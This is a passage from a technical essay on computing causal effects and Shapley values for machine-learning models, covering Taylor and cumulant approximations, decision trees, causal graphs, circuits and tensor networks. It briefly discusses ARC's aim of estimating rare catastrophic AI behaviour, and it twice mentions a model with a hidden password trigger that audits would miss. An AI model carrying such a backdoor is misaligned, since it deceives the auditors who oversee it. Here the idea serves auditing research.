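where d1, d2, d3 and e1, e2, e3 are the average first, second and third derivatives of the activation function over the distributions of the two inputs. A ReLU's average second derivative is not zero, because its bend contributes whenever the input's distribution extends across it. For two standard normal inputs with a covariance of 0.1, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.0008, so a few terms are enough.

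Ancona and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, used this approach for attribution. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), passes a distribution through the network to represent uncertainty about which features are present. According to *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), DASP relies on approximations for weighted sums of independent random variables. It takes a polynomial number of network evaluations, and in their tests sampling methods needed significantly more to reach the same error. However, DASP is not guaranteed to recover the exact Shapley values.

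### Estimating the average output from the weights

In the most ambitious version of this idea, Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. The organisation wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, including in situations too rare to appear in tests.

Cumulant propagation extends the layer-by-layer calculation beyond covariances. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from normal. The analyst chooses a maximum order K, and a higher K gives a more accurate estimate but requires more computation.

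Wu and colleagues had to treat repeated neurons separately to make this work. Two different neurons typically have a small covariance, of order 1/√n in a network with n neurons per layer, so the series above converges quickly. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Truncating the series for terms with repeated neurons therefore leaves a large error, so they compute those terms more exactly. When they removed this and a related adjustment, the error no longer fell with width.

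They tested the method on ReLU networks with random, untrained weights and n neurons in every layer, including the input. The inputs were independent and normally distributed. The mean squared error shrank in proportion to 1/n^K, which matches their theory. They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough.

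The measured gains depend strongly on depth. At a width of 256 and for the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. Counting operations also overstates the method's practical advantage, because it often takes longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to unoptimised code.

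The advantage is greatest for rare outputs, where sampling does worst. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3, and compared their method with sampling, using the compute needed for 5,695 samples. For events with a probability below about 1 in 5,695, sampling was less accurate than always guessing zero. Their method had a relative error of less than 30% even for events 100 times rarer. These results are consistent with the proof that approximation with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, because the proof concerns the worst possible network and the results are averages over random ones.

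### From random networks to trained ones

An analyst could adapt cumulant propagation to compute an ACE by setting one input's mean to the chosen value and its variance to zero. But causal attribution concerns trained networks and real data, and the method has no accuracy guarantee for either. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders will miss them. Wu and colleagues also list extending the method to input distributions known only through examples as an open problem, and this is the usual case for an analyst with background data.

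The Alignment Research Center expects to need extra information about a trained network, in the form of an explanation of which structure matters. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it conjectures that every network has such an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of its list of weights, and that a method that reasons from structure can use it to match the accuracy of sampling in the same time. The post illustrates the potential gain with an output that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The output's probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for the combined event would take about 10¹⁸.

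The conjecture says that such an explanation exists, but finding it could be very hard. The Alignment Research Center therefore also proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, in time proportional to the training time. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that tools for identifying structure as training adds it to the weights are still needed. An auditor who receives only the finished network would not have a record of how that structure was added, and a lender with a password hidden in its model has no reason to provide one.

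Existing evidence on trained networks favours importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways of estimating how often a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, produces a particular rare token. Methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activations beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for this, beat both.

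### Combining the approximation with sampling

Even random networks remain difficult when they are deep. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows, and invites the public to improve on them. The contest opened in May 2026 with networks of eight hidden layers, and the number rose to 32 in June (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, accepts any method, including sampling.

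One entrant combined the two approaches in a weighted average. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) gives a weight of 0.75 to a form of covariance propagation and 0.25 to a form of Monte Carlo sampling. The entrant reports a score 24.85% better than the baseline on 100 public test networks with 16 layers. Averaging helps if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated.

A control variate is a more systematic way to combine an approximation with sampling. Let q be the quadratic function from the Taylor formula, whose average is known exactly. The analyst samples rows, averages the difference f − q over them, and adds the known average of q. Sampling corrects the bias of the Taylor estimate, and subtracting q removes much of the variation that sampling would otherwise have to average out. Once the analyst has computed the gradient and the full Hessian, evaluating q takes no further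 runs of the model.

In the example with three identical features, the difference f − q is −0.008 in 80% of rows and 0.512 in the other 20%, with an average of 0.096. Adding this to the Taylor estimate of 0.104 gives the correct 0.2. The variance of the difference is 0.043, compared with 0.16 for f, so the analyst needs only about a quarter as many rows for the same accuracy. If q is a poor match for the model, the difference can vary more than f, which the analyst can check with a pilot sample.

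## The view that exact answers are reachable when the problem has structure

Sampling and the Taylor method are both approximate, but an analyst can compute the interventional expectation exactly for many models with hundreds of features. The hardness proofs don't rule this out, since they show only that no known method is fast for every model. If the model and the distribution of its inputs can be split into small parts, the long sum reduces to several short ones.

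### Few variables at a time

Adjusting for fewer variables leaves fewer terms to add up. If b variables, each with k values, together block every back-door path, the adjustment formula has k^b terms. When three of a patient's 20 binary covariates are enough, the formula has 8 terms instead of 1,048,576. Each term contains an average outcome E[Y | X = x, Z = z], which an analyst can estimate from records. For a model's output, this average is a sum over the features outside the adjustment set, so a small adjustment set alone does not shorten the exact calculation.

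The calculation gets shorter if the model is a sum of terms that each involve at most q features. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the features are correlated, so each term requires only the joint distribution of its own features. With 100 binary features, a model with a term for every pair has 4,950 terms with four combinations of values each, or 19,800 combinations in total. A term for every group of three features raises the total to about 1.3 million. Linear models have q = 1 and need only the mean of each feature.

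*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that splits any model into such terms. In one of its examples, the average output is 5 with no feature set, 10 with x1 set, 3 with x2 set and 12 with both set. Adding the separate effects of +5 and −2 to the initial 5 gives 8, so the remaining 4 belongs to a term involving both features.

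A complete split has 2^n terms, and the method saves work only if the terms with many features are zero. Statisticians can ensure this in advance by fitting generalised additive models, which allow only terms with one feature and sometimes two. A model trained without such a limit may have no terms with few features. One example is the function that is 1 when an odd number of features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the function's only term apart from a constant involves all n features.

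### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each input through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. An input reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the path, so each path acts as an AND. The tree is therefore a sum with one term per leaf, and no term involves more features than the tree has levels. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP (2022)* identifies this AND structure as the reason a popular algorithm for trees avoids computation that grows exponentially with the number of features.

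Let c_j be the output at leaf j. The interventional expectation is

E[f | do(S = s)] = Σ_j c_j · 1(s fits leaf j) · P(the other features fit leaf j)

The middle factor is 1 if the values s meet the leaf's conditions on the features in S, and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a lender's decision tree predicts the probability of repayment from three binary features: no past defaults (x1), high income (x2) and home ownership (x3). Applicants with x1 = 0 all get a prediction of 0.2. The table shows the three leaves for x1 = 1, with x2 and x3 each equal to 1 half the time.

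| Conditions besides x1 = 1 | Output | Probability if x2 and x3 are independent | Probability if they agree in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With independent features, each leaf's probability is a product of single-feature probabilities, and the interventional expectation is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.625. With the correlated features, it is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.55. The ACE of x1 is therefore 0.425 with independent features and 0.35 with the correlated ones.

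An analyst with background data can count rows instead of estimating probabilities. If five of ten rows have x2 = 1, one has x2 = 0 and x3 = 1, and four have both at 0, the answer is again 0.55, which is exact for those ten rows.

A tree with six levels of splits has at most 64 leaves, however many features the dataset has. A model that adds up 500 such trees has at most 32,000 leaves, and its average output is the sum of the trees' averages. But boosted classifiers usually pass the sum of the trees' outputs through a logistic function to get a probability. The formula then gives the exact average of the sum, but not of the probability. Computing the average probability exactly is #P-hard, because it is already #P-hard for logistic regression on binary features, which is a special case of such a model with one split per tree.

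Correlated features also cause errors when software takes a shortcut with the leaf probabilities. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees (2022)* points out that Tree SHAP implicitly assumes the features a tree splits on are independent of the rest. Friedman's shortcut has a related flaw. For f = x1 AND x2, where the two features agree in 80% of rows, it gave an interventional expectation of 0.8 for a tree that splits on x1 first, but the correct 0.5 for an equivalent tree that splits on x2 first.

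Liu and colleagues prove that the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which relies on the same approximation, can also give different answers for two trees with identical predictions, and that its error can persist even with unlimited data. The version that uses background rows does not have this problem because, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models (2023)* notes, its results depend only on the function the model computes.

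Averaging directly over 10,000 background rows to explain 10,000 inputs takes 100 million model evaluations for each choice of S. FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, first passes the background rows through the tree. For each leaf, it stores which rows would arrive there if the tree ignored its splits on S. It then looks up the stored results for each input, so the work grows with the number of inputs plus the number of background rows, rather than their product. Covering every choice of S multiplies the work per row by up to 2^(D+F), where D is the tree's depth and F is the number of features it uses. That factor is about 1,000 when D and F are both 5, and about 10^12 when D is 10 and F is 30.

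### Sparse causal graphs

A sparse causal graph makes the distribution easier to sum over. If each variable has only a few direct causes, the joint probability is a product of small tables, one for each variable given its direct causes. Variable elimination removes one variable at a time by multiplying the tables that contain it and summing the result over its values. In a chain of 60 binary variables, each step combines a table of two numbers with a table of four. Finding the distribution of the last variable takes 59 such steps, while direct summation has 2^59 terms for each value of that variable.

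The order in which variables are eliminated can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose one common cause influences 59 other variables. Eliminating the common cause first creates a table over all 59, but eliminating the effects first never requires a table over more than two variables. An order has width w if its largest table has w + 1 variables, and the smallest width of any order is the graph's treewidth. For n variables with k values each, an order of width w takes roughly n k^(w+1) operations. With 1,000 binary variables, the best order takes about 2 million operations if the treewidth is 10 and about 2 × 10^18 if it is 50. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb to choose one.

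*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning (2022)* gives the same bound for counterfactual questions. It runs the elimination on a twin network, which joins a copy of the graph for the actual case to a copy for the hypothetical one. The amount of computation can be lower than this bound when the tables come from N records, because most of their entries may be zero. *Graph-based Complexity for Causal Effect by Empirical Plug-in (2024)* shows that the size of the data then also limits the computation, which in some cases grows only linearly with N.

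The relevant treewidth is that of the features and the model together. Sparse relations among the features are not enough to make a model easy to explain, because the model enters the calculation as one table over every feature it reads, unless it too splits into small parts. The earlier hardness proof used independent features, whose graph has no arrows, so the difficulty came from the model.

Darwiche runs variable elimination with symbols in place of numbers and records every addition and multiplication. The record is an arithmetic circuit whose inputs include the entries of the tables, so the analyst carries out the elimination only once. To find the effect of do(X = x), she replaces every entry in X's table with 1, which removes the influence of X's causes, and evaluates the circuit at X = x. Each evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit.

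The analyst also needs values for the network's probability tables. *Estimating Causal Effects from Learned Causal Networks (2024)* describes learning the whole network, including hidden variables, from data and then using it to answer the causal question. When some variables are hidden, this method gives the right effect only if the graph and the observed data determine that effect.

#### Unknown causal mechanisms

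In a structural causal model that includes its noise terms as variables, every other variable is a fixed function of its direct causes. Its conditional probability table therefore contains only 0s and 1s, even if we don't know which entries are 0 and which are 1. Darwiche shows that knowing only that the tables have this form can exponentially reduce the computation needed.

Multiplying by such a table twice has the same effect as multiplying by it once, because its entries are all 0 or 1, which squaring leaves unchanged. A program can therefore put copies of the table in several parts of a product. For given values of the direct causes, only one value of the variable has a non-zero entry, so a sum over the variable has only one non-zero term. If two factors each include a copy of the table, the sum of their product therefore equals the product of their separate sums, which is not true of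 sums in general.

Suppose Y determines X, and X also appears in one table with Z and in another with W. Eliminating X normally requires a table over X, Y, Z and W. If the program instead pairs each of those two tables with its own copy of the table that gives X from Y, it can sum out X from each pair separately and never handles more than three variables at once.

Darwiche defines the causal treewidth as the smallest width this technique can achieve, and proves that it never exceeds the ordinary treewidth. He also gives a family of graphs in which it is much smaller. Each graph has two hidden causes, r variables that depend on the first, r that depend on the second, and r² more that each depend on one variable from each group. For r = 30, the graph has 962 variables, a treewidth of 31 and a causal treewidth of 2. If the variables are binary, the technique reduces the largest table from about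 4 billion entries to 8.

To build the circuit, the analyst must decide how many values each hidden variable can take, and the data rarely determine that number. According to *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects (2024)*, knowing that some variables are functions of their causes can also sometimes make an effect computable from observational data when the graph alone is not enough, even if the functions themselves are unknown.

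### Circuits that allow division

The back-door formula is #P-hard to evaluate on a decomposable and deterministic probabilistic circuit. The formula divides by P(x, z), and summing out the outcome y to compute P(x, z) can destroy the determinism that makes division easy.

Wang and Kwiatkowska avoid this by requiring that x and z alone determine which branch of an addition is non-zero. If the branches correspond to y = 1 and y = 0, both contribute after y is summed out. If they instead correspond to z = 1 and z = 0, only one is non-zero for any given z, both before and after y is summed out. The program can then take reciprocals one branch at a time.

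The back-door calculation has four steps:

1. Sum out y to get P(x, z).
2. Take the reciprocal.
3. Multiply by P(x, y, z) to get P(y | x, z).
4. Multiply by P(z) and sum out z.

If all the circuit's multiplications also divide the variables according to a single tree, the calculation takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) rederives this bound from general rules for combining operations. The square comes from the fourth step, where the program may have to pair each part of one circuit with many parts of the other.

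They also show that the time becomes linear if z alone determines the non-zero branch wherever an addition involves z. The branches of the two circuits then match one to one, and the single-tree condition is no longer needed. For a circuit with a million connections, this reduces the number of steps from about 10^12 to about 10^6. The same analysis reduces the time for front-door adjustment from cubic to quadratic. Front-door adjustment applies when a hidden common cause rules out back-door adjustment but the whole effect passes through variables the analyst can measure.

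These restrictions limit which distributions a circuit of a given size can represent. Wang and Kwiatkowska tested the result by drawing 1,000 data points from each of five known causal networks, learning a circuit from them and computing the back-door sum exactly. They compared the errors with those from counting records.

| Network | Adjustment variables | Error with the circuit | Error with counting |
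|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The circuit's running time increased only about 16-fold from the smallest adjustment set to the largest, so the exact calculation remains practical with 202 variables. Its estimates were better than counting on the three larger sets but much worse on the two smallest, where there were enough records to estimate each average directly. The sum is exact for the distribution the circuit has learned, which can differ considerably from the true one.

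### Tensor networks

For n binary features, a complete table of a model's outputs has 2^n entries. A tensor network represents this table as a set of small tables that share indices. To contract two of these small tables, a program multiplies matching entries and sums over the shared index, as in matrix multiplication. In a tensor train, the small tables form a line, one for each feature.

The model f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) shows why contraction can replace enumeration. With x1 set to 1, the calculation needs only two numbers at each point along the line, the probability that the OR is still false and the probability that it is already true. They start at 1 and 0. If x2 and x3 are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5, averaging over x2 changes the numbers to 0.5 and 0.5, and averaging over x3 changes them to 0.25 and 0.75. The interventional expectation is the final probability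 that the OR is true, 0.75.

Each step multiplies by a two-by-two matrix, so an OR of 60 features takes 60 small multiplications instead of a sum over 2^60 combinations. If neighbouring features are correlated, the calculation must also track the previous feature's value, which takes four numbers instead of two. For the correlated features in the original example, this calculation gives the correct 0.60.

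Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that SHAP values built from interventional expectations can be computed exactly in polynomial time when both the model and the feature distribution are tensor trains. These distributions include independent features, datasets and Markov chains, in which each feature depends on the one before. Decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models convert to tensor trains efficiently. The problem is #P-hard for tensor networks with arbitrary connections, which can represent any logical formula compactly.

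Some very restricted neural networks convert as well. In a binarised network, all weights and activations are 1 or −1, and each neuron checks whether at least R of its inputs have the right sign. A calculation that goes through the inputs in order has to keep a count of up to R for each neuron, so a layer of W neurons has about R^W combinations of counts. The running time of the conversion that Marzouk and colleagues describe includes this factor. For R = 50, the factor is 125,000 with three neurons and about 10^34 with 20.

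Exact explanation takes polynomial time for binarised networks of any fixed width, though the degree of the polynomial grows with the width. Limiting the depth does not help, because the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer.

The main objection to relying on structure is that nobody has a general way to rewrite a large neural network as a small tree, circuit or tensor train without changing its outputs. These networks have thousands of neurons per layer and real-valued weights, and without binarisation it is hard to compute the exact average output of even a single sigmoid neuron.

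### Exact answers about a surrogate

An analyst can instead fit a structured model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and explain the surrogate exactly. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) do this for networks that make predictions about molecules. They choose a subset of atoms, called a coalition, replace the features of all the other atoms with average values, and run the network. A molecule with n atoms has 2^n coalitions, but they run the network on only a small sample of them and fit a tensor network to the results. The tensor network has one small table per atom and a shared index for each chemical bond. Contracting it gives the surrogate's exact Shapley values without running the original network again. The computation required grows exponentially with the treewidth of the molecule's graph, but this treewidth is often low.

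For molecules with up to 20 atoms, they could check the surrogate's Shapley values by running the network on every coalition. On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the average cosine similarity with the true values was 0.993. They report similarities above 0.99 with as few as 50 runs of the network. But cosine similarity ignores scale, so a surrogate that doubled every true value would still get a perfect score.

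Fitting the surrogate can take longer than computing the exact answer in other ways. In one comparison on 20 molecules, a single explanation took 198 seconds with the surrogate and 12 seconds with an exact method designed for graph neural networks. The surrogate was faster only when it answered many questions about the same molecule. For 50 questions, it took 301 seconds, while the other method took 579. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks (2025)*, which presents an earlier version for ordinary tables of features, reports speedups of 25 to 1,000 times over sampling at similar accuracy when training time is spread over groups of similar inputs.

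Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if the surrogate's output is within ε of the network's for every coalition, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the network's. In practice, they measure the average fit on held-out coalitions, which does not bound the largest error. If a lender's network changed its behaviour only for a secret password, the surrogate would miss the password and almost certainly still pass this test.

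Fitting a surrogate only to real inputs can cause a larger error. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every row of the data, each is 1 half the time, and the network computes x1 AND x2. The surrogate g = x1 matches the network on every row. But with x1 set to 1, the network's interventional expectation is 0.5 and the surrogate's is 1, because the intervention creates inputs with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The analyst can run the network on any input, so she can prevent this error by adding altered rows to the surrogate's training data.

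A surrogate also needs the right kind of structure. For example, a model might output 1 when its first 30 binary features match its last 30 in order. A tensor train that processes the features in their original order must carry the values of all the first 30 forward, which takes about a billion numbers. If each feature comes directly before the one it must match, the train only needs to carry two numbers forward. Heidari and Rabusseau found that tensor trains were sensitive to the order of the atoms, and that networks shaped like the molecule were more accurate with the same number of parameters.

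Replacing missing features with their average values also changes the quantity being computed. Each coalition's score is the network's output at one artificial input, which for a nonlinear network generally differs from the interventional expectation. The surrogate is trained on these scores, so contracting it cannot correct the difference.

An analyst who fits a surrogate to the network's output on altered rows can also use the surrogate as a control variate, in place of the quadratic function from the Taylor method. The resulting estimate has sampling error, but it describes the original network rather than the surrogate.

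## The added cost of Shapley values, which average over every set of features

An ACE measures how the average output responds to one feature, but it can mislead when features act together. In the earlier example where f is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, both ACEs are zero if each feature independently equals 1 with probability 1/2.

An analyst who suspects that two features act together can set both jointly, which takes four averages if they are binary. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, so checking them all takes 760 averages. If she doesn't know how many features act together, she has to check larger groups too. Shapley values cover every group, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features.

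### The formula and an example

Like the SHAP score described earlier, a feature's Shapley value is the average change when that feature is added to the coalition, over all n! orders of adding the features.

Let S be a coalition and s the values of its features in the input being explained. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, score it by its interventional expectation, v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)], where Y is the outcome to explain, such as the model's output. Grouping the orders by which features come before feature i gives

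φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all coalitions of the other features. With this choice of v, φ_i is a do-Shapley value, also called a causal Shapley value.

In the earlier model f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), x2 and x3 agree in 80% of cases. We assume x1 is independent of them and equals 1 half the time, and we explain the input (1, 1, 1) in the model's own graph.

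| Features set to 1 | v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| x1 | 0.60 |
| x2 | 0.50 |
| x3 | 0.50 |
| x1 and x2 | 1.00 |
| x1 and x3 | 1.00 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.50 |
| All three | 1.00 |

In two of the six orders, x1 comes first and raises the average output by 0.30. In the other four, x1 raises the average by 0.50. Its do-Shapley value is therefore (2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50)/6 = 0.43, and x2 and x3 get 0.13 each. Like SHAP scores, the three values add up to the output minus the average output, here 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The ACEs, with 0 as the reference value, are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.25. They add up to 1.10, although the output can never change by more than 1.

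A do-Shapley value also depends on how often the feature takes each value and on the rest of the input, neither of which affects an ACE. If x1 were 1 in 90% of cases, its do-Shapley value would fall to 0.09, because setting it to 1 would rarely change anything, but its ACE would still be 0.60. For the input (1, 1, 0), the do-Shapley value for x1 is 0.39 instead of 0.43.

In the example where both ACEs are zero, each feature has a do-Shapley value of 0.25 for the input (1, 0). Setting either feature first leaves the average output at 0.5, and then setting the other raises it to 1.

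### Two exponential sums

There are 2^n coalitions, and each has its own average to compute. A coalition of s features leaves n − s others to average over, which takes k^(n−s) terms. Adding these up over all coalitions gives

Σ_s C(n, s) k^(n−s) = (k + 1)^n

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The total follows from the binomial theorem, but there is also a direct reason for it. In each term, a feature is either held at its value in the explained input or free to take any of its k values, so it has k + 1 options.

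For 20 binary features, that comes to 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 terms. They involve only 1,048,576 distinct inputs, so a program can store the model's output for each input and use it about 3,325 times on average. If the features are independent, the program can also avoid most of the additions by averaging out one feature at a time, which takes about n · 2^n steps, or 21 million. Even with both savings, the computation grows exponentially with the number of features, and 40 binary features give about 10^12 distinct inputs.

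Shapley values still require a sum over every coalition of features when the inputs are sampled. A sample of 18,445 background rows is enough to keep the error of one average below 0.01 with 95% confidence. With that many rows, scoring every coalition of 60 features would take about 2 × 10^22 model evaluations, or more than 600 million years at a million evaluations per second. Even with a single background row, there would be 2^60 coalitions to score.

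### Sampling the coalitions

The simplest remedy is to sample the orders as well as the inputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) describes permutation sampling, which draws random orders and averages the change in output when each feature is added. In the model's own graph, the analyst can draw a background row and an order together, then replace the row's features one by one, in that order, with those of the explained input. Running the model on the original row and after each replacement takes n + 1 evaluations for n features and gives an unbiased estimate for every feature.

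If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, each change lies between −1 and 1, and by Hoeffding's inequality 73,778 passes are enough to keep the error for any one feature below 0.01 with 95% confidence. For 60 features, these passes take about 4.5 million evaluations instead of 2 × 10^22. For 20 binary features, they take about 1.5 million, which is more than the number of distinct inputs, so the exact calculation can take fewer model runs.

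KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It approximates v(S) by v(∅), the score of the empty coalition, plus one number for each feature in S. It chooses the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error over coalitions, subject to their sum equalling the full coalition's score minus v(∅). If the regression includes every coalition and weights those of size s in proportion to 1/(C(n, s) · s · (n − s)), the solution is exactly the Shapley values. Using only a sample of coalitions gives an estimate that approaches these values as the sample grows.

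These weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, the coalitions of size 1 have about five times the total weight of those of size 10. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes LeverageSHAP, which instead samples based on how strongly the solution can depend on each equation. This quantity, the leverage score, equals 1/C(n, s), so every size gets the same total weight.

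General results on least squares give this rule a guarantee. For n unknowns, sampling of order n log n equations in proportion to their leverage scores gives, with high probability, a fit almost as good as the best possible one. This guarantee covers only the fit, so the Shapley estimates can still have large errors if features interact strongly, because even the best sum of single-feature numbers then fits v poorly.

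### Exact values for decision trees

TreeSHAP works through a tree's leaves instead of sampling coalitions. The version that uses background rows explains an input against one row at a time, then averages the results.

For a given leaf, let a be the number of features on its path whose conditions only the explained input meets, and b the number whose conditions only the background row meets. The altered row reaches the leaf when the coalition contains all of the a features and none of the b features. Features whose conditions both rows meet don't matter, and if neither row meets some feature's conditions, the altered row never reaches the leaf. When the leaf's output is c, the Shapley formula simplifies to c · (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! for each of the a features and −c · a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! for each of the b features.

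The earlier lending tree has features for no past defaults (x1), high income (x2) and home ownership (x3). An example calculation compares the applicant (1, 1, 1), whose prediction is 0.9, with the background applicant (0, 0, 1), whose prediction is 0.2.

- The leaf for x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 has output 0.9 and needs both values from the explained applicant, so x1 and x2 get 0.45 each.
- The leaf for x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 has output 0.6 and needs x1 from the explained applicant and x2 from the background one. It adds 0.30 to x1 and subtracts 0.30 from x2.
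- The leaf for x1 = 0 has output 0.2 and needs x1 from the background applicant, so it subtracts 0.20 from x1.

The fourth leaf requires x3 = 0, which neither applicant has. The totals are 0.55 for x1, 0.15 for x2 and 0 for x3, and they add up to 0.7, the difference between the two predictions.

With 500 trees of 64 leaves and 100 background rows, explaining one input requires going through 3.2 million leaf-row pairs, however many features there are. The answer is exact for the chosen rows. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP needs no background rows, but it has the errors with correlated features that Liu and colleagues described.

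### One causal model for every coalition

In the world's causal graph, overwriting columns in a table no longer gives v(S), so the analyst has to estimate each coalition's effect from data. Earlier methods derived a separate formula for each coalition. In an example from Parafita and colleagues, age affects both education and salary, so the effect of setting education is the expected salary given education and age, averaged over ages. Other coalitions need different formulas, each with its own statistical models to train, and n features can require up to 2^n formulas.

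Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model on the known causal graph. To score a set of features, they fix those features in this model, simulate the others and average the outcome. If the graph and the observed distribution together determine an effect, any causal model with the same graph and distribution gives the same answer, so the learned functions don't have to match the real ones.

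They tested this on simulated data, where they could compute reference values from the original causal model, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The models that reproduced the data distribution best also gave the best do-Shapley values, and a linear model did worst. But the method depends on having the right graph, and errors in the learned distribution carry over into the explanation.

Even with a single model, the number of coalitions to evaluate is exponential in the number of features. The Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm reduces the number of evaluations by finding coalitions that must have the same effect. If A affects the outcome Y only through B, then setting A makes no difference once B is fixed, so {A, B} has the same value as {B}. The algorithm removes every feature whose paths to the outcome all pass through other members of the coalition, then stores the value of the remaining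 set and reuses it.

In tests on random graphs with up to 20 variables, the share of coalitions that needed their own evaluation approached the probability of an arrow between two variables as the graphs grew. When that probability was 10%, the algorithm saved about 90% of the evaluations. A fixed percentage of 2^n still grows exponentially with n. Parafita and colleagues also sampled 1,000 orders on one graph with 100 variables. The algorithm reduced the running time from 26 minutes to about 21, and a cache that recognised only identical coalitions reduced it to about 25.

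The saving disappears if every feature affects the outcome directly, because then no coalition is reducible. This happens when the outcome is the output of a model that reads all its features. Parafita and colleagues reply that careful feature selection should leave out some of the variables. That may be good advice for someone building a model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

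### Merging coalitions with the same effect

Witter and colleagues use the same observation to build an exact algorithm. They group coalitions that have the same effect because of the graph, and represent each group by its smallest member, which they call an irreducible set. If there are r groups, the analyst needs r values instead of 2^n.

Consider the chain A → B → C → Y with binary variables. Let A be 1 half the time, let B match A and C match B in 75% of cases, and let Y match C in 90%. For an input in which A, B and C are all 1, the eight coalitions form four groups:

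| Coalitions | Irreducible set | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | 0.5 |
| {A} | {A} | 0.6 |
| {B}, {A, B} | {B} | 0.7 |
| {C}, {A, C}, {B, C}, {A, B, C} | {C} | 0.9 |

A Shapley value is then a weighted sum of four numbers. For C, the weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1 for the last group and to −1/3, −1/6 and −1/2 for the first three, so its Shapley value is 0.9 − 0.5/3 − 0.6/6 − 0.7/2 = 0.283. The values for A and B are 0.033 and 0.083.

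The small value for A shows again how an ACE and a do-Shapley value differ. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises the average of Y from 0.4 to 0.6, so its ACE is 0.2. But A has no further effect once B or C is fixed, and in four of the six orders at least one of them is fixed before A.

To find the groups without listing all coalitions, the algorithm starts from the full set and removes one member of its irreducible set at a time. In the chain, removing C from {A, B, C} leaves {A, B}, removing B leaves {A}, and removing A leaves the empty set, so each step reaches a new group. The total running time is O(r(n + e + T)), where e is the number of arrows in the graph and T is the time to compute v for one coalition.

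The method is therefore fast only when r is small. Witter and colleagues say that r ranges from n to 2^n. It is smallest when the graph is a chain, which has n + 1 groups if we count the empty set, and largest when every variable affects Y directly. On 156 real datasets, they found that r was often well below 2^n, though they report the values only in a plot. They used only datasets small enough to check by scoring every coalition, and the four they describe in detail have five to eight features, so the results are weak evidence about graphs with hundreds of variables. They also learned the causal graphs from the data, and a different learning method could give different values of r.

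Witter and colleagues prove that the analyst can find out in advance whether the data and graph determine all 2^n effects by checking only the n effects of setting one variable on its own.

If r is too large for an exact answer, the algorithm can stop early and estimate the rest. It has been combined with LeverageSHAP and with RegressionMSR, which adds a fitted regression model to Monte Carlo sampling. The table shows the median relative squared error for different numbers of computed coalition values, each given as a share of r.

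| Share of r | LeverageSHAP | LeverageSHAP with grouping | RegressionMSR | RegressionMSR with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0082 | 0.0098 | 0.0079 | 0.00038 |
| 50% | 0.0019 | 0.0048 | 0.00088 | 0.000011 |
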